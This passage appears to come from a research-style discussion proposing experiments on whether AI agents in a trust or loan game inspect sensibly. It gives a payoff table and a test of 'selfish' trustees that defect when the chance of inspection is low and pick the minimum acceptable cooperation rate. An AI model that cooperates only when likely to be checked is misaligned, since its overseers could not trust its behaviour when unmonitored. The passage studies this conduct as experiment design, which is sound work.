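Both simulation papers are theoretical, so it would take an experiment to show whether AI agents use inspection sensibly. Letting two agents play the first loan game isn't enough, because if the trustee defects exactly 2% of the time, blind trust and inspection earn the investor the same amount and neither choice is a mistake.

It's more informative to tell the investor what proportion of scripted trustees will defect:

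| Trustees that defect | Trust blindly | Inspect | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.8 | 17.8 | 0 | Trust blindly |
| 10% | 8 | 16 | 0 | Inspect |
| 95% | −94 | −1 | 0 | Refuse |

An investor that inspects in all three cases is ignoring the cost, or may just tend to gather information. Adding an inspection that costs the same but reveals nothing would help distinguish these explanations from a sensible response to risk.

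To test the trustee, the experimenter can fix the probability of inspection and ask the trustee for a program that either cooperates or defects. A selfish trustee should defect when that probability is 70% and cooperate when it is 90%. To test for shaving, the experimenter can let the trustee choose any cooperation rate and tell it that an investor who inspects will accept a rate of 5/6 (about 83%). If the investor always inspects, a selfish trustee should choose 5/6. With the partial-trust option, it should choose about 88%, and a trustee that still chooses 5/6 probably hasn't worked out how the investor would respond.
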